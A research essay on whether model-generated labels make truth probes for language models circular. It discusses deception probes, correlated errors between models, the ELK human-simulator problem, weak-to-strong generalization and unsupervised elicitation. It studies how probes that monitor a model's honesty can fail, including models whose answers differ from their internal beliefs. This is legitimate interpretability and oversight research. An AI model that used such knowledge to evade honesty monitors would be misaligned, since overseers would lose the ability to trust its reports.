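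### Why the choice of facts mattered so little for deception probes

As described earlier, Natarajan and colleagues found that the set of facts explained only 2.5% of the variance in their deception probes' scores, which seems to suggest that none of this matters much.

That doesn't carry over to truth probes, because each fact appeared under both the honest and the dishonest instruction. In a simplified picture, the activation for fact i is the sum of a part f_i for the fact and a part g for the instruction. The average difference between the two classes is

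(1/n) Σ [ f_i + g(dishonest) − f_i − g(honest) ] = g(dishonest) − g(honest).

The facts cancel in the subtraction, whether they are famous or obscure, well or badly worded, known or unknown to the subject model. Natarajan and colleagues used logistic regression, which doesn't subtract, but the facts are no more useful there because they carry no information about the label.

For a truth probe, the label is a property of the fact, and there is no instruction to separate the classes. The difference between the class averages is

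μ(true) − μ(false) = average f for true statements − average f for false ones,

so the facts determine the whole direction.

The facts also account for a smaller share of the variance when scores vary more between instructions. Some of Natarajan and colleagues' instructions concerned harmless behavior, such as joking, and would be expected to produce poor deception probes. If the AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.10, a share of 2.5% would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.016 from the facts alone. If the overall standard deviation were 0.032, the same 0.016 would account for a quarter of the variance.

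By contrast, Liu and colleagues' probe of truth itself generalized much better when trained on many datasets than when trained on one.

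## Whether one model's judgement can label data for reading another's

The charge that generated labels make truth probing circular rests on three premises:

1. The labels record what the generator takes to be true.
2. Researchers fit the probe to those labels and then score it against more labels from the same generator.
3. On the statements they use, the truth, the generator's verdict, the subject model's belief and common opinion almost always agree.

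If all three hold, a high score can't show which of these four properties the probe reads. It may well be truth, but the score would be much the same if it weren't.

Levinstein and Herrmann made a general version of this argument. They list "Sentence is believed by person X" among the properties a probe could learn instead of truth, and person X is ChatGPT when ChatGPT supplies the labels. They add that if some labels are wrong, a probe might score higher by reading a property such as "commonly believed" than by reading truth. The same objection applies to human labelers, but generators may make the problem worse because a generator and a subject model have usually been trained on much the same text.

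### Three probes and a thousand statements

Suppose a generator mislabels 60 of 1,000 statements. The subject model is wrong about 80 of the 1,000, including 40 that the generator mislabelled.

| | Subject right | Subject wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator right | 900 | 40 |
| Generator wrong | 20 | 40 |

Now take three ideal probes. One reads truth, one reads the subject's belief and one reads the generator's verdict.

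| The probe reads | Score against the generator's labels | Score against true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 94% | 100% |
| The subject's belief | 94% | 92% |
| The generator's verdict | 100% | 94% |

The probe for the generator's verdict scores highest against the generator's labels, and the probes for truth and for the subject's belief tie below it. A researcher who used this score to choose a layer or a training method would choose the wrong probe. The truth probe scores highest against correct labels, but the verdict probe still scores above the belief probe. Even correct labels can therefore mislead someone who wants to know what the subject believes.

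Only the 60 statements on which the two models disagree can show whether a probe tracks the subject's belief or the other model's verdict. The 40 shared mistakes don't help, because two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false statement give the same answer. On the 60 disagreements, the belief probe matches the facts 20 times and the verdict probe 40 times. A random test set of 200 statements would contain only about 12 disagreements. It is more efficient to ask both models about many statements, keep those on which they differ and look up the facts. Even then, the subject's answer to a neutral question is only a stand-in for its belief.

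Better models disagree on fewer statements. If the generator were wrong about 10 of the 1,000 statements and the subject about 20, with 5 in common, they would disagree on only 20. The labels would be more accurate, but having fewer disagreements would make it harder to tell what the probe had learned.

The ideal truth probe also cannot be fully achieved, because a probe reads only the subject model's activations. If the subject has only ever learned a misconception, its activations contain nothing from which to work out the fact. A probe can be more accurate than the subject's beliefs only where the subject has information that those beliefs don't reflect.

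### Which premises a researcher can remove

The labels can come from people instead of the generator. Marks and Tegmark used a set of common claims that GPT-3 had written and people had labeled as true, false or neither, and kept only the claims on which the labelers agreed. One of the claims labeled true is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which a botanist might accept but a cook would not. When people label from memory, the labels reflect common opinion instead of the generator's opinion, and a probe can learn common opinion just as easily.

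Suppose the 40 shared mistakes in the example are popular misconceptions. People checking from memory would correct the generator's other 20 errors but miss these 40. Against the corrected labels, the truth and belief probes would both score 96%, and the probe for the generator's original verdict would score 98%. The corrected labels are more accurate, but the probes rank in the same order as before. The truth probe could rank first only if the checkers looked the statements up.

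Researchers can also score a probe against labels from a different source. Azaria and Mitchell did this by training on tables and testing on ChatGPT's facts, and Ying and colleagues did it by testing probes trained on Gemini's claims against a human-made ethics dataset. But independent labels expose a verdict probe only on statements where the generator is wrong. In the example, such a probe still scores 94% against the facts. Scoring the probes separately on the generator's 60 known errors shows the difference much more clearly. The truth probe gets all 60 right, the belief probe 20 and the verdict probe none.

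The hardest assumption to remove is that truth, the labelling model's verdict, the probed model's belief and common opinion all agree. The assumption is harmless if the probe will only sort statements like "The Earth orbits the Sun", but it matters for misconceptions, disputed findings and claims too difficult for anyone to check, which is where people would most want a probe.

Marks and Tegmark showed how to separate truth from one property that a probe could track instead, the likelihood of the text. In their statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement. In the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gave "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that does well on both sets can't be relying on likelihood alone. Probes they trained on likely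 and unlikely text with no factual content did worse than chance on some of the sets where the correlation was negative.

The same method would work for a generator's verdict, given a test set in which the generator is wrong as often as it is right. Statements for this test set could come from the gap between the two models' training dates. If the subject's training data run a year later than the generator's, they may cover events that the generator can only guess about.

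### How often models share their mistakes

The size of the problem depends on how much two models' errors overlap. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of statements that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models had error rates of 6% and 8% and their errors were independent, they would share about 5 mistakes per 1,000 statements. The 40 shared mistakes in the example correspond to a correlation of 0.55 between their errors.

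In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured this correlation for 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They gave pairs of models the same false claims and counted how often both accepted them. With difference-of-means probes, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, a correlation of 0.36 gives 28 shared mistakes and 84 disagreements, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 22 and 97. These counts are rough, because the correlations cover only false claims and come from models that were wrong more often than those in the example.

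Choosing a generator from another family therefore helps a little, but it may not reduce the number of shared mistakes, since the other model may also be less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues found that 9.8% of false claims were accepted by both models when the models came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With logistic regression, the rate was lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

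Other researchers have found larger overlaps in multiple-choice tests, where models can be wrong in different ways. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

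The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more on wrong answers when they are more accurate or come from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with accuracy using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Newer generators probably make fewer mistakes, but the subject may share a larger proportion of them.

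Some shared mistakes can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their answers were false. Counting contradictions alone proved that at least 11% of them were false.

This check misses the error when a model labels a false claim true and its opposite false, because the two labels are consistent. A generator with the misconception about the five senses will make this mistake.

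The activations can help identify these cases. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two models' probes had both accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. A score based only on the probes' confidence reached 0.77. A researcher could use a score like this to decide which statements to look up first.

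### A reader that learns to predict its labeler

The labeler's mistakes matter more if a probe can learn to reproduce them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this danger for a much more powerful system in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Someone could tamper with the camera, so researchers train a second network, called the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal state. They label its training examples by watching the videos and judging what happened.

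Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts what the AI has computed about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If people label every training example correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so the labels can't favor either one. Any labeling mistake favors the simulator, because it copies the mistake. The two reporters give different answers later, when a clever theft leaves a normal-looking picture on the screen.

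In truth probing, the probe is the reporter and the generator takes the place of the human labelers. The 60 wrong labels in the example show how strongly training could favor the simulator. Because 6% of the labels contradict the facts, a probe that reads only truth minimizes its logistic regression loss by giving its answer a probability of 0.94 every time, for a total loss of about 227. A simulator, which reads the generator's verdict, could give 0.999 every time and reduce the total to about 1.

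The best reply is that a linear probe can't simulate anything. The reporter Christiano and colleagues imagined could run a long computation of its own, including a model of how people think. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of numbers the subject model has already computed, so it can recover the generator's judgement only if the subject's activations encode that judgement, or something close to it, linearly. There is little reason to expect a subject model to compute how Gemini would label a sentence about chromosomes while processing that sentence.

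The strength of this reply depends on how the researcher fits the probe. Suppose an activation's first number is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Its second number is 0.3 if the generator calls the statement true and −0.3 if it calls it false, so the subject represents the verdict only weakly. If the generator's errors fall equally on true and false statements, the difference of means between the statements it labels true and those it labels false is (1.76, 0.6). A false statement that the generator calls true, at (−1, 0.3), scores −1.58, and the probe correctly calls it false. The probe would follow the generator's verdict instead of the truth only if the second number were almost as large as the first.

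Logistic regression behaves differently on the same data. Without a penalty on large weights, it will fit all 1,000 labels by giving the second number more than 3.3 times the weight of the first. It then classifies as true every false statement that the generator took to be true. Real activations are noisy, which makes a faint signal harder to exploit, but the simpler method is still safer if the generator's mistakes are the main concern.

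The generator's verdict can get into the subject model's activations in at least two ways. First, a model trained to predict human writing probably represents what people generally believe, and a generator's misconceptions will often match common opinion. Second, the statement's wording can reveal the verdict. If a generator uses "primarily" mostly in sentences that it judges to be true, any probe can learn to predict the verdict from that word, even if the subject model represents nothing about the generator.

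A researcher could test whether the generator's verdict can be read from the activations by collecting equal numbers of statements that the generator gets right and wrong, with true and false statements in both groups. Truth then predicts the verdict only half the time. If a probe trained to predict the verdict does better than chance on new statements, the activations contain something that correlates with the generator's mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar idea, which is to recognize a human simulator by its similarity to another model known to predict people.

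Christiano and colleagues also suggest training several reporters, using labelers who make different mistakes, and treating a case as suspicious if any reporter flags it. For truth probes, this could mean training one probe on Gemini's labels, one on Claude's and one on labels from tables. Models' errors overlap, which limits how much the first two probes can add to each other, so the probe trained on tables is probably the most useful.

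They point out that if a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, it can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. This applies even better to truth probes, which may need far fewer examples. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted directions to 50 labeled questions and gained nothing from using 100. One person can look up 50 answers in an afternoon, so a generator can supply varied sentences without anyone relying on its judgement for the labels.

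### Learners that do better than their labels

A learner doesn't necessarily copy a labeler's mistakes, even when it could. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker ones. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student closed:

(student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model when it learns from correct labels. If the labeler scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the share is one half. Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when it learned from a labeler at the level of GPT-2. The students closed only about 10% on a harder task, predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer.

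Most of these students were fine-tuned models, but Burns and colleagues saw similar trends with linear probes. They also trained a linear probe on the frozen activations of a newer vision model, which had been trained without category labels. The probe's training labels came from AlexNet, an older image classifier that labeled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The probe reached 64.2%, about 40% of the way from AlexNet's accuracy to the 74.9% it reached when trained on correct labels.

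This seems to happen because the student already represents the right distinction, and the labels mainly indicate which one to use. That is encouraging for truth probes. If truth is prominent in the subject's activations, mostly correct labels may be enough to find it.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues took activations for science questions from SciQ and trained a labeling probe on only some of the numbers in each activation. The student probe was given all of them, so it could reproduce the labeler's answers exactly. It hardly improved on the labeler, and it agreed with the labels more often than the labels were right. When the researchers replaced the labeler's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labeler's own, the student recovered roughly the labeler's original accuracy, because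 it averaged out the random errors but still learned the labeler's.

Generated labels probably work the same way, with one-off errors averaging out and widely held misconceptions remaining. Burns and colleagues also tested the extreme case by adding the labeler's opinion to every prompt. The students then closed 0.2% of the gap, compared with roughly 20% without it. A generator whose wording reveals its labels comes worryingly close to adding them to the prompt.

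Two results suggest ways to make copying less likely. Students often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted the labeler's errors. Stopping training at the best moment closed another 15% of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives similar advice based on theory, with bounds that depend on the labeler's accuracy and calibration. In 180 training runs with 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when they differed more from their labelers.

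In truth probing, the generator is usually the stronger model and the subject a smaller open one, which is the reverse of the weak-to-strong setup. The weak-to-strong results apply more directly when the subject knows more than the generator. Suppose the generator is still wrong about 60 statements, but the subject is wrong about only 10, of which 5 are shared. A probe that reads the subject's belief scores 94% against the labels and 99% against the facts. A probe that reads the generator's verdict scores 100% against the labels and 94% against the facts. A researcher who sees only the generator's labels would therefore mistake any shift from the first probe towards the second for an improvement.

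This case will become common if researchers want to read models that know things nobody else does. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about it. Their strong models had no training in imitating weak ones, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say. A recent subject model may already represent the opinions of chatbots quite well, since its training text probably contains a lot of chatbot writing.

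### When the subject labels its own statements

The circularity objection comes closest to being right when the same model is both generator and subject. The two then share every mistake, so there are no disagreements that could show whether a probe tracks the model's beliefs or its verdicts. A perfect score shows only that the model's answers can be predicted from its activations, which is expected because the model computes its answers from them.

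If the subject's answers express its beliefs, someone who wants to read those beliefs could use the answers as labels. This would remove the mismatch that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to, between correct labels and what the subject has learned. But people want truth probes largely for cases in which a model's answers differ from its beliefs. If the subject has learned to answer a question falsely even when asked neutrally, self-labeling will mark the false answer as its belief.

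How often this happens depends on how much information a model's activations contain beyond what it outputs. Armstrong and colleagues tried to measure this extra information. For each of 50 questions with known answers, they ran the correct answer and the wrong ones through a model and subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one. They averaged these differences into a single direction and used it to choose answers to new questions. As a baseline, they took the answer whose text the model gave the highest probability.

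The table gives the percentage of correct choices on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Most probable answer | Direction from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4 | 66.5 |

On TruthfulQA, the baseline had an accuracy of 28.7 to 39.5% in five models, and directions fitted to that benchmark had 72.1 to 81.2%. When answers were tested singly, the direction separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for probability.

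Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models' activations contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect. The science results support this, but the baseline is the probability of an answer's text, which is weak because it also depends on the answer's length and how common its words are. A model may do better if asked directly which answer is right. The gains on TruthfulQA are harder to trust, because wording alone predicts many of its labels. In two of the three models they compared, the TruthfulQA direction was nearly at right angles to the science direction, and the science direction didn't transfer to TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues think this is because models represent several kinds of correctness. Another possible explanation is that the TruthfulQA direction partly reflects style.

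Gorbett and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because their models judged each claim directly. After adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, the answers of two models both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time, and probes on the same two models both did so 9.1% of the time. The probes were more accurate, so the activations contained information that the answers missed. But the probes' errors were about as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 and 0.25). Probing a model's activations therefore doesn't seem to avoid the misconceptions it shares with other models.

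Even where activations contain more information than the output, the extra information need not be a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a nephew who predicts stock prices by reversing the forecasts of an uncle who is always wrong. The nephew's predictions are excellent, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. A probe trained on true labels is like the nephew, because it will use anything in the activations that helps to predict the label, whether or not the model uses it in the same way.

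Information that a probe finds counts as the model's belief only if it affects what the model does. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding their truth directions to activations and watching the output change. This test doesn't depend on who wrote the labels, so it is one of the better answers to the objection that the method is circular. A direction for "commonly believed" would still pass the test if the model relied on common opinion when judging statements.

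### Labels that come from no model

A researcher can avoid relying on the generator's judgement by taking labels from a table, a calculation or a measuring instrument. The generator can still write the sentences. For example, a researcher might give it a measured boiling point and ask for one sentence with the right figure and one with a wrong figure. The label then depends on the measurement, as long as the generator copies the number correctly and adds no other claims.

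Mathematics offers the strictest labels. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, and its result doesn't depend on how plausible the theorem sounds. Someone must separately check that the formal theorem means the same thing as the English sentence used for the probe. A label of "false" requires a proof of the statement's negation, because failing to find a proof doesn't make a statement false.

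These sources cover a narrow range of subjects, and the subject model may not have learned the answers. They are most useful for labelling surprising results in a test set. When a theorem is true but most people would expect it to be false, the correct label differs from common opinion and possibly from the generator's label.

Accurate labels still can't guarantee that a probe tracks truth. Christiano and colleagues' direct translator and human simulator do equally well when every label is right, so training finds whichever is easier to learn. The four properties in the charge of circularity are also not the only ones a probe could track instead of truth. Von Klinski and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts of the kind that tables supply could track whether a reply obeys instructions, and correcting the labels would not have changed that.

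### Training without labels

Unsupervised methods look for truth in the activations without labels, so there is no labeler to imitate. One of them, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on pairs of contradictory statements without marking which is true. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment, the probe learned to detect "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann explain why consistency rules out some properties a probe might be tracking but leaves far too many to identify truth. For any property, the probability that a statement is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, is 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be perfectly consistent, because it treats everything else as the opposite. The same goes for a probe for "true or commonly believed".

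These methods tend to find whatever feature stands out most. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several of them on data with a deliberate distraction. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B saw two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers picked one at random and added a remark that a character agreed with it, added extra punctuation, or changed its tense. These changes had nothing to do with correctness, but they made the methods perform worse, and the more noticeable the change was to the model, the worse the methods performed.

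The most realistic test used public statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two labels. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. With comments from news sites, they tended to pick out toxicity regardless of the prompt.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets with few or no false examples, and sets that mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, including probes trained with labels on an easy task, comparing numbers, in the hope that they would also work on harder ones. Combining several unsupervised probes, or adding easy labeled examples to the unsupervised training, helped only in some cases.

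Generated statements avoid one of these difficulties, because a researcher can ask for equal numbers of true and false ones, but they make another more likely. If a generator writes its false statements in a recognizable style, that style may be the most noticeable difference between the two groups, and an unsupervised method could pick up the style instead of truth. The method also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the orientation with the higher AUROC, which requires at least a few labels.
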